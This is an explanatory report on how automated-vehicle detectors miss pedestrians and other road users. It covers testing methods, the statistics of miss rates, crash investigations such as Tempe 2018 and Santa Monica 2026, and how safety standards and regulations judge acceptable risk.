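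Labels can also be in the wrong place. A lidar that takes a tenth of a second per sweep records different objects at different moments, and a car at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres during one sweep. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports position errors of up to 2.5 metres in the datasets it examined, which include Argoverse 2 and TruckScenes. With a 2-metre cut-off, a detector that correctly placed a car whose label was 2.5 metres off would be given a miss and a false alarm. The errors changed benchmark scores by more than the typical improvement from one leading method to the next.

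Some datasets exclude misses by design. Lyssenko and colleagues note that nuScenes drops the label of any object that returned no lidar or radar points. The rule removes labels for objects that are briefly hidden, but it could also remove the label for a person whom the camera recorded and both lidar and radar missed.

### Finding misses without human labels

A detector that runs after the drive can be much larger than the one in the car, and it can use later frames. If it finds a child 10 metres away, it can trace the child back to the frames at 50 metres, where the car's detector may have missed the child. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using strong networks in this way, then using a smaller set of human labels to check how well disagreements between the two detectors indicate real errors. But both detectors may have learned from similar recordings, and so may miss the same unusual stroller.

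Disagreement between sensors also points to misses, and it can even give an estimate of how many objects both sensors missed. Suppose the camera finds 950 pedestrians, the lidar finds 900, and 855 of these are the same people. If the sensors' misses are independent,

total pedestrians ≈ 950 × 900 / 855 = 1,000

Together, the two sensors found 995 different people, which leaves about 5 that neither found. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If a parked van or a heavy downpour makes both sensors miss the same people, the estimate of how many were missed will be too low.

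*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal language for checks that often need no labels. An engineer can write a rule that an object must not change class once the car has classified it, or must not jump across the scene between frames. Software then searches recordings for violations. The search can find cases where the detector loses a stroller for half a second and then detects it again, but a stroller that is never detected breaks none of these rules.

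When a car brakes, testers also have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that testers can reconstruct this in simulation, but the answer depends on the model they use. They also show that when a log of failures doesn't separate misses from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two misses and two false alarms. An assessor who knew only that there were four failures would have to guess how many were misses.

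### Ways to get more encounters

Since a company can't easily wait for 30,000 stroller encounters, it can search for them, stage them or simulate them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that choosing difficult situations doesn't by itself give a failure rate. Testers also have to know how often each situation occurs:

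overall miss rate = sum over situations of (share of encounters × miss rate in that situation)

Without those shares, engineers may spend their time on problems that rarely happen. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

A company with many cars can search their recordings for strollers, including recordings from cars that people were driving. But the search relies on a detector too. Suppose it finds 30,000 encounters with strollers, none of which the car's detector missed, but overlooks 30 others because the strollers look unusual. If the car's detector also missed those 30, the true miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. People can look for such cases in a random sample of the remaining recordings, though they would have to watch a lot of footage with no strollers.

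**Staging encounters on a track** lets testers know exactly what is in the road, but at 50 runs a day, one track would need 600 days to produce 30,000 encounters. Testing the same few strollers repeatedly also reveals little about others. A detector that finds all 10 models on a track every time could still always miss up to 26% of all models. The choice of dummy can hide a serious failure, as the 2025 IIHS tests showed when neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Regulators can make a test harder to prepare for by changing its details. Hoss and colleagues describe UN rules for automated lane keeping under which the testing body picks the exact conditions, including where to place pedestrians near the edge of the sensors' view.

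**Simulation with importance sampling.** A simulator can produce dangerous encounters far more often than they happen on the road, and testers can then correct for this. They give each simulated encounter a weight:

weight = share of real encounters / share of simulated encounters

Suppose half-hidden strollers on rainy nights make up 0.1% of real encounters, and a detector misses 10% of them but no others. Its true miss rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester simulates 2,000 encounters, half of them with half-hidden strollers on rainy nights, and the detector misses about 100. The tester weights each miss by 0.002, which is the real share of such encounters (0.1%) divided by their simulated share (50%). The estimated miss rate is then 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A random sample would need about a million encounters to include as many misses.

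The estimate covers only what the simulator can produce. If another 0.01% of real strollers have a shiny cover that always makes the detector miss them, the true miss rate doubles, but a simulator with no such covers still gives 1 in 10,000. Simulated strollers may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Zhao and colleagues say there is no rigorous method for converting the difference between simulation and reality into a level of risk.

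**Counting near misses.** Near misses are more common than crashes, so testers can measure their rate sooner. They could record how much time the car had left to brake when it first detected each stroller. Suppose that in 2,000 encounters, the car had less than two seconds to spare in 20 cases and less than one second in 2. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each second, about 0.2 of the 2,000 detections would come too late, which is 1 in 10,000. But strollers that the detector never finds don't follow this pattern. A search for hard braking would omit these worst misses too, because the car doesn't brake for them.

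**Weighting misses by danger.** Testers can also get more from the encounters they have by counting dangerous misses more heavily. The criticality score that Lyssenko and colleagues used in training could serve for this. It is

κ = (2 × time score + distance score) / 3

where both scores run from 0 to 1, and the distance score at distance d is 1 − (d / d_max)². If d_max is 50 metres, a pedestrian at 10 metres has a distance score of 0.96 and one at 40 metres has 0.36. A detector that finds only the farther of the two has an ordinary recall of 50%, but a recall weighted by the distance score of just 27%.

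The result depends on how the tester defines danger. Lyssenko and colleagues added the distance score because the time score alone could rate a pedestrian beside a slow car as safe. Weighting also doesn't make up for a small test set, because setting aside the harmless errors, as Kaul and colleagues did, leaves far fewer to count. That makes it less certain how common the dangerous ones are.

### Software updates

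All these calculations assume that the miss rate stays the same throughout the test, but companies keep changing their software. If a company releases a new version every 20 million miles, each version has only about 200 stroller encounters, enough to show a miss rate below 1.5%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that the evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. According to the paper, data from earlier versions is unlikely to be usable for machine-learned parts, because engineers can't explain in enough detail how those parts work.

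Retraining can also make a detector better at finding one kind of object and worse at finding another, as CenterPoint's scores for rare and common classes showed. A new version could miss fewer pedestrians overall but more wheelchair users.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors reuse some of the old evidence. An assessor states how confident they are in a few specific beliefs, and the method calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs and the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to new software versions and new environments. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. If the assessor has reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, the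 car needs fewer new miles.

The conclusion is only as reliable as that belief. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any new testing, they can then be only 85% sure that the new version meets it. After several updates with the same doubt each time, the original miles would provide little assurance.

Recordings stay useful for longer than miles driven. A company with 30,000 recorded stroller encounters can run a new detector on all of them and inspect every stroller the old version found and the new one missed. This works for detection because the stroller is in the recording whatever the software does. It doesn't work for testing how the whole vehicle drives, since a car that braked earlier would have recorded different frames from then on. New cameras or a new sensor position also make old recordings less representative.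 If engineers retrain the detector on the encounters it missed, it will probably pass those encounters next time without being any better at new ones. The company therefore has to keep some recordings away from its engineers, and replace them once the engineers have studied the misses.

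## What have crashes and recalls shown about missed road users?

In the best-documented crashes, the car detected the person before hitting them, but it predicted their path wrongly, lost track of them or could not stop in time. This doesn't show that outright misses are rare, because investigators study collisions and most misses don't cause one. The table lists the main cases and the kind of failure in each.

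| Case | Did the car detect the hazard? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | Wrong class, wrong predicted path, late response |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Probably not once she was under the car | Wrong response after a collision |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Yes | Misjudged the damage a collision would do |
| Waymo, cat, San Francisco, 2025 | Unknown | Drove off with the cat underneath |
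| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Yes, in the cases Waymo has explained | Decision to drive on |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Yes, according to Waymo | Child hidden until too late to stop; speed in dispute |

### Tempe, 2018

The NTSB worked out second by second how the software in an Uber SUV classified Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The SUV was approaching her at about 44 mph.

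| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
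| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Every time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. Whenever a classification lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software again predicted that she would travel along her lane. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved about 6 metres sideways between the first detection and the last 1.2 seconds. A tracker that kept her earlier positions could have measured that movement without classifying her.

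The car had enough room to stop. It needed about 42 metres, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and still almost 50 metres away at 2.5 seconds.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s². During that second, it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over, but didn't alert the operator. It then braked at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police found that it could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road, so full braking with 1.2 seconds left could have cut its speed by more than half.

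Uber relied on its operator to cover these gaps, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

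After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to apply its maximum braking even when that could only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had studied this crash more closely than any other, so the prediction is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

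### People and animals that drop out of view

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), a human driver would probably have stopped. In the recall that followed, Cruise said that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car had pulled over instead of staying where it was.

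California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Investigators often depend on the company involved for recordings and logs, so this kind of evidence can be unreliable.

A month after the crash, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents in which staff warned that the cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, according to the article, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror. Cruise replied that children were its highest safety priority. The car in that test failed to respond correctly to a dummy it had detected, but the documents also described trouble recognising children, which is consistent with the low benchmark scores for children.

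In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. Video shows he was under the stopped car for several seconds before it pulled away, while a woman crouched beside it and tried to lure him out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Another Waymo hit an unleashed dog in the city weeks later. It is unclear from either account whether the car had detected the animal.

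Sensors on a car's roof and sides have little or no view of the ground beneath it, so a better detector might not have helped KitKat. But if the car had detected him going under it, the tracker could have kept a record of him until he came out. This creates a risk of false alarms, because a cat may leave unseen on the far side and the car can't wait indefinitely.

One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 involves a similar lapse. A Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer from view. The directions still applied, and a collision followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

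### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, says the Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

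Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's faster braking made a large difference, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

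The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a demanding standard for reaction time, because many real drivers are tired or distracted. The two impact speeds are also consistent with a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the modeled human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the model starts only when the child becomes visible, so it doesn't consider whether the driver should already have slowed down. In his view, the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who would expect children to appear between cars during school drop-off. NHTSA raised the same question in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation. The document mentions other children,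 a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The Waymo had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. The car was traveling well below the 25 mph limit at the crash site.

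A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance that took the car from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

A 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before the crash site. If the Waymo had still been driving at 15 mph, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it just short of her. The margin is small and Waymo's speeds are approximate. But even if the company's comparison is accurate, it omits that driving about 2 mph slower would have been an easy way to avoid the crash.

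The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't include when the car detected the girl. In November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned the NTSB and NHTSA investigations without reporting a finding from either. Until they publish one, Waymo is the only source for the claim that its car detected her immediately.

### Poles, chains, debris and poor visibility

Between September 2016 and the fatal crash in March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. IEEE Spectrum reports that most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane. A car can also hit a fixed object it has detected, as Waymo's 2024 recall over poles showed.

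In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because older software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had already updated the cars, and NHTSA closed its investigation that July. A chain is thin and returns few laser points, so a car could easily miss it. The car could also detect the chain but wrongly treat it as something it can drive through. The collisions alone don't show which failure occurred.

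Collisions with debris are much harder to find in public records. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They classified 76 as non-crashes, including cases in which a car ran over small debris or was hit by a parking gate's arm. This was sensible for comparing crash rates with those of human drivers, but it removed some of the incidents that could show how well the cars detect small objects.

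In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, can recognise when visibility is too poor and respond appropriately. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. The agency had received reports of four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, after cars using the system entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

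Recognising poor visibility is a separate ability from detecting people in fog. A system that can't find a pedestrian in dense dust can still be safe if it recognises the dust and slows down or hands over to the driver in time. The Tesla system requires a driver to supervise it, so these crashes also involve human failures and can't be used to calculate a miss rate for a robotaxi.

### When detection isn't the problem

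Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 involved cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with its red lights flashing, then moved on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation. The software was designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car was waiting for a bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

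NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Nobody was hurt, but in one case a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo detected a school bus in Austin, stopped, and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

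In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

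Riggs had told KQED in January that the fleet learns as it grows, so it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". He also cautioned that the school-bus incidents were not all alike, and the January case supports him. Even after a software fix, a vehicle can still pass a stopped bus because of bad advice, which is just as dangerous for a child getting off. So the violations after the recall may not mean that the original fix failed, only that it covered one of several ways a vehicle can end up passing a stopped bus.

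Waymos also drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks in the spring of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's summary. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled the cars. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide.

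Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent fix. It first responded to the flooding problem in a similar way, by removing high-risk roads from its service areas. Both measures shrink the operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions in which the cars may drive. This reduces the risk immediately but doesn't make the cars any better at handling the situations they now avoid.

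### Crash rates for the whole fleet

Individual crashes can't show how common such failures are. To estimate that, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers. They can do this for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage, but most other companies release little or no mileage data.

| Type of crash | Who did the analysis | Data | Compared with human drivers |
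|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash worth reporting to police | Researchers at IIHS | Driving to the end of 2024 | 68% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | Waymo-led study | 56.7 million miles | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | Waymo-led study | 56.7 million miles | 82% fewer |

The second and third rows come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study. In December 2025, when the fleet had passed 100 million miles, Waymo still claimed 92% fewer pedestrian-injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. By September 2026, its figure for serious-injury crashes was 95%.

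These percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on few crashes. If human drivers would have had 50 pedestrian-injury crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis had 4, the reduction is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%, even if the human rate is known exactly. If human drivers would have had only 10 crashes and the robotaxis had 1, the reduction is 90%, and the interval runs from about 44% to almost 100%.

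The IIHS analysis is the more independent of the two, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on reports written by the companies. Its main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report trivial contacts that human drivers rarely report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If two of the three researchers did not agree, they settled the case by discussion. Only 22% of the crashes met that test, including those marked "maybe".

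Kusano and colleagues instead handled the mismatch by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues call this reasonable but note that it assumes the unreported human crashes resemble the robotaxis' minor ones. About a third of American injury crashes go unreported to police, so the adjustment matters, but it can't plausibly explain a 92% reduction. Leaving out every unreported injury crash would lower the human rate by a third, and the reduction would still be 88%.

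Teoh and colleagues also could not match the human figures to Waymo's by time of day or type of vehicle. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate before 2025, so their 68% figure can't be applied to the closed-lane problem. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Bloomberg was more sceptical in January 2026 and said in its headline that we don't know.

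The pedestrian figure is still good evidence that Waymo's cars usually detect ordinary pedestrians. If they often failed to detect people in their path, they would almost certainly injure more of them, and those injuries should appear in the count whatever cause the company gives. Detection alone can't explain the low count, however, because the cars also keep to speed limits and have no drunk drivers.

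### What crash records leave out

A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still do badly in a rare situation. Koopman says the available data suggests Waymos are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses, although nobody has been hurt.

Crash records can't show whether the same is true of strollers and wheelchairs. Teoh and colleagues recorded whether a crash involved a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or someone on a scooter or similar device, but had no separate category for people in wheelchairs or pushing strollers. Even a separate count would be too small to help. If human drivers would have injured two wheelchair users over the same miles and the robotaxis injured none, the 95% confidence interval for the robotaxis would still extend to 3.7 injuries, nearly twice the human number.

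Most detection failures don't appear in crash data because nothing touches the car, so the data make the car look more reliable than it is. Suppose a robotaxi fails to detect a person with a stroller 50 times, and in 49 of those cases the person steps back in time. The public record then contains one crash, and if the company gives a vague account of it, a reader can't tell that the car failed to detect anyone.

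Reports have also become less informative about small contacts since June 2025, when NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds closer to those for ordinary crashes. The change will make comparisons with human drivers easier, but contacts with debris, gate arms and chains are among the incidents most likely to go unreported.

Companies' own recordings are much better evidence, but outsiders usually get details from them only after a serious crash, as in Tempe. Even then, the official report may take more than a year.

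## What risk from missed road users is acceptable?

Since a regulator can't demand zero misses, it has to decide how many to allow and whether detectors may miss some groups more often than others. Safety standards differ on both points, and applying them to one hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet kills 50 pedestrians in a year, 4 of them in wheelchairs, and human drivers would have killed 100 over the same miles, 2 of them in wheelchairs. The fleet has cut deaths among people on foot from 98 to 46 but doubled deaths among wheelchair users. Its detector misses wheelchair users in daylight and in plain view because its training data contained few wheelchairs.

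### Four standards applied to one fleet

A positive risk balance means that automated cars cause less harm in total than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission recommended it in 2017 as a condition for approving such cars. The fleet meets this condition because 50 fewer people die. It would still meet it if it killed 40 wheelchair users, as long as it killed fewer than 60 people on foot. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences in drivers' experience, impairment and conditions. A total can also hide differences between victims.

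British health and safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit:

cost > disproportion factor × deaths prevented × value of preventing one death

Suppose retraining the detector would prevent the 2 extra deaths a year for five years, preventing a death is worth £2 million, and the factor is 3. The company must then pay up to £60 million for a fix, however good its overall record is, but it could refuse to pay £100 million for a new sensor. ALARP therefore gives less protection to small groups. A fault that doubled deaths among people on foot would justify spending about 50 times as much, because there would be about 50 times as many deaths to prevent.

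Most engineering standards for automated driving require the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 applies this to hazards from a system that hasn't broken but isn't good enough, such as a working detector that misses someone. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case but sets no maximum death rate. Czarnecki and Salay say developers should consider how much crash risk a wrong perceptual decision creates and whether that risk is reasonable.

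The fleet's developer and its critics could easily disagree about what is reasonable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, to judge performance problems by their frequency and severity within the declared operational design domain. The developer could point out that 4 deaths a year is infrequent. Critics could reply that death is the most severe harm and that the company knows the cause. The critics have the better argument if a fix is affordable, because it is hard to call it reasonable to leave a known, repairable fault in place.

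The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the car with a careful and competent human driver, the same legal benchmark that applies to people, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page on government-commissioned research. Such a driver would notice a wheelchair user crossing in daylight, so the fleet falls short of the benchmark in these encounters. The Department for Transport's draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), also tell manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Doubling one group's deaths while halving everyone else's seems disproportionate in the ordinary sense of the word.

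| Standard | Does the fleet pass? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Yes | Total deaths |
| ALARP | Only if it has made every affordable fix | Cost of the remaining fixes |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Disputed, probably not once the fault is known | What counts as reasonable |
| Careful and competent driver (UK draft) | Probably not | Conduct in each situation and risk to each group |

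A regulator might not be able to prove the fault from deaths alone. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, it would still have a 14% chance of killing 4 or more in a year. Under the British draft, a car's behaviour is judged before approval, so an examiner could look for the fault without relying on deaths, by putting a dummy in a wheelchair on a test track.

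### What the law requires now

The United States has no national standard for how well an automated vehicle must detect people. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), a law firm's review from October, describes rules that vary by state. New York requires a licensed driver behind the wheel, while Texas, Arizona and Florida allow tests with nobody in the car. Federal law applies the idea of unreasonable risk mostly after the fact, when NHTSA investigates a possible defect or oversees a recall.

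That may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. In September, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The department has not yet issued these standards. NHTSA's recent proposal, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, covers lamps and manual controls.

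Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reports that the January draft would make manufacturers submit a safety case to NHTSA, though they could certify it themselves. The House bill has not advanced since February, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Before approval, European Union Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer's documents to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. The regulation's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is an overall rate, so the invented fleet could meet it without fixing its detector.

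Britain has passed its Act but hasn't finished the principles, so the details of the "careful and competent" test aren't settled yet. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and monitor their cars in service, and the cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says the safety case must show that any remaining risk is below "unreasonable risk".

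The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties, and neither version took effect everywhere at once. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries in one treaty six months to object to their version, so it can't take effect before late January 2027, though UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the other treaty, including the United States, must start its own process to adopt the rules or say why it can't.

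Manufacturers will also have some freedom to choose the human driver they compare their cars with. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better. A company could follow that guidance with a comparison that covers pedestrians in general without mentioning wheelchairs.

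### How well do human drivers notice people?

After many collisions, drivers say they looked and saw nobody. Crash researchers call these "looked but failed to see" crashes, and experiments show how they can happen. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018) asked people to judge whether photographs of traffic showed safe situations. The last photograph contained an unexpected vehicle, which 65% of people missed when it was a motorcycle and 31% missed when it was a taxi. These figures aren't miss rates for driving, because photographs lack the movement that helps drivers on a real road.

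People also miss things more often when they rarely encounter them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Safety in Numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where drivers were slower to detect motorcycles when motorcycles were rare and buses when buses were rare.

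Detectors also have trouble with rare classes, but for a different reason. The volunteers knew what a tool looked like and had grown used to finding nothing. A detector isn't affected by long stretches of finding nothing, but it may never have learned to recognise a wheelchair.

Human drivers also miss pedestrians in the dark. In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (2005), Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry had people drive on a closed road at night. With low beams and glare from other headlights, the drivers recognised only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. Without glare, they recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips on the moving joints. Clothing that helps drivers see a pedestrian can also stop a car from detecting them. In the IIHS tests, a Honda and a Mazda did not slow at all when the pedestrian wore a similar pattern of strips.

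Tests with low-beam headlights have generally found that drivers recognise darkly dressed pedestrians only when they are tens of metres away. A driver at 55 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop. Many ordinary drivers on unlit roads are therefore going too fast to stop in time for a person in dark clothes.

Human drivers already put wheelchair users at greater risk. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in Road Crash Mortality among Pedestrians Using Wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated that wheelchair users' death rate as pedestrians was 36% higher than that of the whole population. In about three-quarters of the fatal crashes, there was no sign the driver had tried to avoid the collision. An automated fleet that was only as safe as human drivers for each group would preserve this inequality.

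### Average, sober or attentive?

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers cover 5% of the miles but cause 40 of the 100 pedestrian deaths. The other drivers cause 60 deaths over 95% of the miles, so they would cause about 63 if they drove all the miles. An automated fleet that caused 70 deaths over the same distance would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the sober, attentive ones.

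Comparing a fleet with the average driver makes sense for estimating how many lives it saves, if its rides replace average driving. But robotaxis often replace taxis, whose drivers are more likely to be sober than people driving home from a bar. A careful driver is the better comparison for judging what a car did in a particular crash, since courts don't excuse a driver who hits someone on the grounds that many other drivers are drunk.

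The British government has consulted the public on this for years. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All the respondents wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. In a later consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. *Automated vehicles* reports that people in government workshops accepted this standard more readily once they understood that it was stricter than matching the average driver.

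The draft principles require any data on human drivers to represent people who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Nobody collects crash rates for that group, because police reports don't record how many miles careful people drive. Partly for this reason, the draft describes behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, and sets no numerical target. The department also says that small early fleets wouldn't produce enough data to check a number, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to approve a car. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

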